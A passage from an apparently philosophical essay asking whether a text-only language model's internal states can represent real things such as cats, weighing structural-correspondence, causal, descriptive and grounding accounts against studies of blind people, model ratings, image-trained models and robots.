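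The colour results raise a similar doubt. Abdou and colleagues found that one set of static word vectors scored 0.23 on their ranking test, almost the same as BERT.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how text could produce such patterns. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of dates. The paper proves that these frequencies lead simple word-embedding models to arrange places and times in particular shapes, and finds similar shapes in larger models. The shapes are often curved. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) found curved arrangements for places and release dates in a Llama-2 model, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that longitude in particular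 doesn't seem to follow a straight line. A curved map can still preserve which places are near one another, so these findings don't count against a correspondence.

The model may use the arrangement even if it comes from word statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics* holds that the arrangement matters because the model uses it to compute answers. But it is still unclear whether the arrangement represents cats or text. If people mention related animals together, the distances between activations could match both the animals' relatedness and the statistics of their names. Williams warns that a match with the world may be only a side effect of a match with the text.

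### Newman's objection

Even a close structural match with the world would not be enough for representation. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure if we are free to choose the relations. Suppose a cupboard holds four mugs. We can assign one mug to each activation in the table and call two mugs "close" if their activations are close. The mugs now have the same structure as the activations, but the activations don't represent mugs.

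Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that Newman's objection doesn't apply to language models, because the measure of distance between activations is fixed and the relations that matter are ones people can recognise, such as one thing being a kind of another. Fixing the distances doesn't answer the objection, since the mug example used the activations' real distances and invented a relation among the mugs. Requiring recognisable relations excludes the mugs but still leaves several candidates for what the activations represent, because different sets of things can stand in the same recognisable relations.

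In the table, cats and lions are equally related to dogs, and equally related to trout. If we match the cat-related activation with lions and the lion-related activation with cats, the order of the distances still fits the order of relatedness. So the activation that occurs when people discuss cats could just as well be about lions. Patel and Pavlick's rotated grids show the same limitation. GPT-3 performed equally well when north pointed east, so the relations among its direction words did not determine which way north was, and the model needed examples to establish it.

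More animals and relations would help separate cats from lions. For instance, lions live in prides, and most cats don't live in groups like that. But this helps only if something in the model already represents living in a pride, and it is no easier to determine what that state is about. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that structure alone may not settle the referent, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

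### Using a correspondence to succeed at a task

Williams adds the condition that a system must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. He draws on Shea's work and divides the condition into two parts.

One requirement is that the system's processing responds to the relations between its internal states. The shades of neurons might by chance match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. For language models, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the model added a list of numbers to an activation, which changed its output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the model was processing other countries, it often made the right capital more likely, such as Beijing for China,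 though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams treats this as suggestive evidence that a model can use the relations between its activations.

Success must also depend on how well the internal relations match those in the world. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help the frog catch flies. The mugs fail for the same reason, since their arrangement doesn't explain why a model gives good answers about cats.

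This condition raises the problem of text again, because a text-only model may have only textual tasks. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and most people don't hear about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. A match with word statistics might fully explain the model's success at the textual task.

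Williams replies that a model's training determines its task, so preference tuning can give it the task of answering truthfully. Even a model with only pre-training might use internal structure that corresponds to the world as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce likely mistakes. Whether any model works this way is an empirical question.

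In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen and colleagues came close to testing whether language models succeed because their activations match geography or because they match text. They altered two models' activations for city names. Moving the activations away from those that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that both models had only pre-training, so the researchers should have measured success by how probable the answers were as text, not by whether they were true. The researchers also left out the comparison with word statistics that he proposes. The experiment supports the claim that the models use these activations, but it doesn't show which match explains their success.

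On Williams's account, a state can represent cats even if no cat caused it on that occasion or stands in the relation to it that Stampe or Fodor describes. The account still relies on causation, because what counts as success depends on training. It therefore moves the causal link from the activation to the training, and still faces the problem of whether judges reward the truth or only what they believe.

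### Picking out cats by description

Perhaps a model can represent cats by describing them, as scientists describe causes they haven't observed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers soon found Neptune near where he had predicted. Before they found it, he could think of it as the planet responsible for the irregularities. Goldstein and Levinstein think a capable model could form hypotheses about the source of its text, and these might work in the same way.

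Neptune did affect what Le Verrier observed, but descriptions can also pick out things that have had no effects. Someone can wonder about the heaviest cat alive in 2090, although that cat hasn't been born yet. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every representation needs a causal link with its object. But she can wonder about that cat because she can already think about cats and weight.

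A text-only model would need similar resources. Suppose it represents cats as the kind of thing that purrs and chases mice:

there is exactly one kind x such that x purrs and x chases mice.

This singles out cats only if the model can represent purring, chasing and mice. One could describe those in turn, by a method that Frank Ramsey proposed for scientific theories, which replaces each unexplained term with a variable:

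there are a kind x, a kind y, a property P and a relation R such that x has P and x bears R to y.

This description means only that some things stand in some relations. Nothing in it is specifically about cats, so Newman's objection applies. A description with a thousand variables would have the same weakness if none of its terms had a referent of its own.

At least one term therefore has to get its referent in another way. For a text-only model, the most promising candidates are words and sentences, which it receives directly. If it could also represent people and causes, it could think of cats as whatever kind of animal people were usually responding to when they wrote "cat", even if its simplest representations were all about text and its production. But this description fits cats only because cats influenced the writing, so the causal chain is still essential. There is also little reason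 to think that a cat-related activation has such elaborate content.

### Two planets with the same text

Putnam's suggestion that cats might turn out to be robots controlled from Mars can be used to test whether internal structure is enough to represent cats. Suppose that cats, lions, dogs and trout are animals on Earth but robots on a distant planet, Robot Earth. The robots' makers modified older designs in the same order in which the animals evolved on Earth. The robots purr, bleed and have kittens, and nobody living with them has discovered that they are robots.

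By coincidence, people on the two planets have written exactly the same text, including many sentences that call cats animals. Engineers on each planet train a model on this text, with the same starting weights and the same procedure, and the two models end up identical. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The two models have the same internal structure.
2. The model on Earth represents animals, and the model on Robot Earth represents robots.
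3. So internal structure alone doesn't determine what a model represents.

One reason to accept step 2 is that the sentence "Cats are animals", which both models may print, seems to be true on Earth and false on Robot Earth, where people have always been wrong about cats. Correspondence with the world can't explain this difference, because in both models the distances between activations match the ancestry of Earth's animals and the history of the robots' designs equally well. The relevant difference seems to be that animals led people to write the text on Earth, and robots led people to write it on Robot Earth. If step 2 is right, the causal origin of the text helps to determine content.

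Søgaard would probably reject step 2. He criticises theories on which a model can refer to things only if it was trained in a certain way. These theories imply that some copies of a model understand language while other, identical copies do not, which he finds absurd.

But identical things can differ in what they represent. If Judy and Trudy pose for separate photographs that come out exactly alike, one print is still of Judy and the other of Trudy. The difference between the models on the two planets is also smaller than the one Søgaard objects to, because both represent something. Søgaard himself holds that internal structure naturally fixes some concepts, such as colours, while chains of communication fix others, such as proper names. Two identical models could then refer to different people by the name "Peano", and it is unclear why they couldn't also differ in whether they represent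 cats.

Someone who denies the difference could say instead that both models represent the same broader kind, such as small furry things that purr. This fits what Søgaard calls weak reference, a relation between a model's states and some other representation of the world, such as an image model's. Photographs from the two planets would look alike, so a mapping from words to images would be the same on both. But the broader kind includes both Earth's animals and Robot Earth's machines, and if "cat" covers both, then "cats are animals" is false even on Earth. One could restrict the kind to things on the model's own planet, but content would then depend on the model's surroundings again.

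Another reply is that being an animal is part of what "cat" means. Both models would then represent animals, so their contents would be the same, and Robot Earth would have no cats. But someone on Robot Earth who types that her cat is asleep on the sofa would then be saying something false, even if she can see it clearly. It seems more plausible that she is talking about the robot, as Putnam judged, and is wrong only about what sort of thing it is.

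The case is far-fetched, since the texts, and therefore the models, would differ as soon as a vet on Robot Earth opened up a cat and published what she found. But the coincidence only has to be possible, because the argument is about what determines content, not what is likely to happen. Anyone who says that the two models' states have the same content also needs a reason not to say the same about the thoughts of people on Earth and Twin Earth.

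## What perceptual contact with cats would add

Perception gives a child who grows up with a cat several things, and representing cats may not require all of them. Many people doubt that a text-only model can represent cats, probably because it has never seen, heard or touched one.

Perceptual contact with cats gives a person a causal link to them, since they cause some of her experiences. She also learns to tell cats from other animals, and comes to know how they look, sound and feel. A person can have some of these without the others. Someone with an allergy may sneeze in a dark room because a cat is there, without recognising that it is a cat. Someone who has seen cats only in photographs can recognise the first one she meets. Someone who has read a careful description knows roughly how cats look, but may still mistake a fox for one.

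In Putnam's example, people who can't tell elms from beeches still think and talk about both trees, which suggests that representing something doesn't require being able to recognize it. Knowing how it looks doesn't seem necessary either. Someone who believes that cats have scales is wrong about cats, so her belief must be about cats. Perception would also provide a causal link to cats, but text already provides an indirect one. A critic who thinks that perception is essential therefore needs a further reason.

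### Harnad's requirement

Harnad, who devised the example of the Chinese dictionary, gives such a reason in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). On his account, a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to. Most words can be grounded indirectly, through definitions and descriptions. But grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down", because definitions lead only to more words. He reports that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. These words can differ from person to person, but a text-only model has no directly grounded words to start from.

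On Harnad's account, a person who knows from experience what fur, claws and small animals are can learn the word "cat" from a book, without ever having met a cat. Harnad can therefore accept that newspaper readers think about uranium, and that Papageno, alone in his room with a radio and a telephone, can think about cats.

An anonymous correspondent suggested to Harnad that a language model is like a blind person, who learns about the visible world from people who can see it. Harnad replied that blind people, and even Helen Keller, who was also deaf, understand what others tell them by connecting it with their own experience rather than borrowing the speaker's.

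Harnad makes a similar reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose 2023 abstract claimed that some models stand in the right causal-historical relations to the world. He thinks the relation that matters is the learner's own capacity to recognise and handle things. In his view, no language model has this capacity, so a model's words mean something only to its readers. He thinks a robot might have it if it could deal with the world about as well as a person does over a lifetime.

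Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensory experience can't solve the problem by itself. Someone might connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the feeling of kicking a ball, but these are further representations, and a theory still has to explain how they come to be about anything. This objection works best against Harnad's original 1990 proposal, which connected symbols with internal images and sensory features. Picking up a cat relates a child to the cat itself rather than to another representation. But this doesn't solve the distality problem, since the state that guides her hand correlates with patterns on her retina as well as with cats.

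### Whether causal theories support the requirement

Causal theories require something like recognition. On Stampe's theory, for example, cats would cause CAT in good conditions and foxes would not. But a mind doesn't have to recognize things with its own senses. Fodor allows physicists to detect protons with instruments, and someone who can't identify elms could presumably rely on a botanist in the same way.

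Another difference is that Premise 1 of the causal objection requires a causal relation to cats, whereas Harnad requires perception of enough things, which may or may not include cats. A person who has handled horses and horns can think of a unicorn, so she meets Harnad's requirement although no unicorn has ever affected anyone. Cats have affected a text-only model through text, but the model fails Harnad's requirement because it has perceived nothing.

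Harnad's best argument is that definitions can't all depend on other definitions. The last section reached a similar conclusion about structure, which can't pick out cats unless at least one term gets its referent in some other way. Harnad assumes that this other way must be perception. A causal theorist can answer that any suitable causal relation would do, and that text about cats causally affects a model. If Harnad replies that the words would still mean nothing *to* the model, he seems to be asking whether the model understands them, which is a different question from whether its states represent anything.

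So an objector can add Harnad's requirement to a causal theory, but can't derive it from one.

### What blind people know about animals

Research on blind people helps to show how much knowledge of animals' appearance depends on sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with 35 sighted people online. Participants read animal names in Braille or print. They ranked animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. From sets of three animals, they picked the one whose shape differed most. They also chose whether animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

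The two groups' average rankings by size were nearly identical, and 15 of the 20 blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted ones. For the piles, Kim and colleagues calculated how often each group put each pair of animals together and correlated the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups agreed perfectly about which pairs belong together most. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

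The blind and sighted participants differed mostly on details. Only the sighted group consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said that elephants do, while almost all the sighted participants chose skin for both. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted participants picked the parrot as the odd one out in shape, but most blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

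Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. For example, they might infer that a hippo has fur because most land mammals do. If they mainly remembered what sighted people told them, they should know most about whatever is easiest to describe. Sighted participants described their colour piles briefly and consistently, with labels such as "black and white", but their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. Yet the blind and sighted groups agreed most about shape and least about colour. Inference was sometimes more accurate than looking. More than half of the blind participants answered correctly that sharks have scales, but the scales are so fine that most sighted participants chose skin.

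The result for colour has another possible explanation. In a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the disagreement about colour may reflect what people leave unsaid rather than how blind people learn. Text-only models would have this problem too, although they read far more than anyone hears in conversation.

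According to *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge but differ most about animals, for which blind participants listed fewer perceptual features. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted participants judged similarities among birds and among mammals differently, but that parts of blind participants' brains were still specialised for living things.

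Most of the blind participants have probably never touched a hippo. Those who answered that hippos have fur were still wrong about hippos, so a person can apparently represent an animal without recognising it by sight or knowing how it looks.

A blind person is only partly comparable to a text-only model. She may have had a cat on her lap, felt its fur and heard it purr. When she infers that a hippo has fur, she already knows what fur feels like. The research is therefore evidence against requiring vision, but it is compatible with Harnad's requirement of some direct experience.

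### What models learn without the senses

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) included a language model in a similar comparison. They asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Individual answers from one group of sighted people had an average correlation of 0.72 with the averaged answers of another. For blind people the figure was 0.59. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals.

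Like the people, GPT-4 gave more colours to objects whose colours serve a purpose. When it explained its answer about manuals, it referred to most manuals "I've seen", a phrase it presumably learned from people who had seen manuals. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model reasons about why people make colourful things or only reproduces patterns in a very large amount of text.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked beyond colour and compared models with people on about 4,442 words. For each word, people had rated how much they experience the thing through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. They had also rated seven features not tied to a particular sense or action, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is.

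Four models gave the same kind of ratings. For each feature, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Training data | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
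| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models trained only on text didn't reach the human level for any sense or action. To examine the effect of images, Xu and colleagues used people's ratings to measure how closely each feature was related to vision. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features closest to vision, and this closeness accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. It accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

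The evidence that images made the difference is weaker than these figures suggest. GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Gemini did not reach the human level for any sense although it was trained on images. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was trained on images, since Xu and colleagues say it was, while Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. If that version did learn from images, their results are weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

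All four models in the table are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts and still found a large, consistent difference between the properties people list and those models list. It also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life, so a model may have some of this information even when its answers differ from people's.

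A model's ratings are evidence of what it knows about human experience. If it underestimates how much people experience cats by touch, it lacks some knowledge that cat owners have. But someone who has only read about cats also lacks some of that knowledge, and she can still think about them.

### Photographs and sentences

Goldstein and Levinstein state the challenge from the senses for a model whose only input is text. Many current models also train on images, so the challenge in that form doesn't apply to them. Even if it succeeded, it would rule out representation only in text-only models.

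Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. A model can meet their conditions of information and selection through text, so training on images isn't necessary. To show that it isn't sufficient, they use CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP has one network that turns each picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for each caption. Training makes a picture's list similar to its own caption's list and different from the lists for other captions.

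A photograph of a cat links CLIP causally to the cat, but CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions. Nothing in that training clearly favours states that track cats over states that track pictures and descriptions of them, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states are about cats. Other systems, such as Flamingo, connect an image network to an existing language model whose weights stay fixed. On their view, the language model's states keep whatever content they already had, and the new connection only links them to states that respond to pictures.

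A photograph comes between the cat and the model, as a sentence does. Someone decides to take it, a camera produces a file, and the model receives numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. So one could say that an image-trained model has contact only with photographs, just as a text-only model has contact only with text.

There is a real difference, though. If an owner mistakes a fox for her cat at dusk and writes that the cat is in the garden, her sentence is false. If she photographs the animal, the picture shows a fox whatever she believes. A photograph also records details that nobody thought to mention, such as a notch in the cat's ear. It can therefore raise the limit on how much information about cats reaches a model:

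I(cat; activation) ≤ I(cat; text and photographs).

The right-hand side can't be smaller than the information in the text alone, and it is usually larger.

Still, the important difference is between records that depend on someone's beliefs and records that don't, which isn't quite the difference between images and words. An electronic cat flap might print "Cat in, 19:42" when it detects the cat's microchip, and those words don't depend on anyone's belief that the cat came in. A painting of a cat may depend on what the painter believes about it, and someone can edit a photograph to add a cat that was never there. Causal theories can treat records that don't depend on beliefs as more reliable, but Stampe, Dretske and Fodor give no reason to think that only those records can support representation.

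Images matter more for recognition. A model trained on photographs can respond to a live picture of a cat that nobody has described, so a cat in front of the camera becomes part of the run-time history. Images also change the result of Fodor's test. If text about cats no longer affected the activation, cats could still affect it through pictures, which is impossible in a text-only model. "Text about cats" is then no longer the obvious content, although "words or pictures of cats" remains a rival to "cats". Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model that receives images still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

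### Robots that learn from what they do

A robot body doesn't automatically give a language model that history. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model divides a request into simple steps, and a separate system carries them out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about.

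They judge more recent systems differently. Engineers made RT-2 and OpenVLA by further training models already trained on text or images, so that they turn camera images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as later examples. Their training combines images and language with records of movements and information about the position of the robot's own body. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a result in the world.

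How far this is true depends on how the training measures success. A model trained to copy recorded movements scores well by matching the recording, so a recording of someone dropping a cup would teach it to drop cups. The cup affects training only through the person who made or chose the recording, much as cats affect preference tuning only through the judges. If the score depends on whether the cup ends up on the shelf, the cup affects training much more directly.

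A robot that learns to move cups has no new connection with cats. Suppose someone asks it to keep the kitchen door shut so that the cat can't get out. It may have learned about doors by opening them, but its cat-related activations still come from text and pictures. Harnad could allow that its word "cat" is indirectly grounded if the robot can recognise and handle enough other things. A causal theorist who requires direct contact with cats would say that the robot still lacks it.

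If a robot were learning to feed a cat, the cat might walk away, refuse the food or knock over the bowl, and these responses would help determine which of the robot's states training kept. The robot could also learn to recognise the cat through its camera and, if it had touch sensors, learn something about what a cat feels like to touch.
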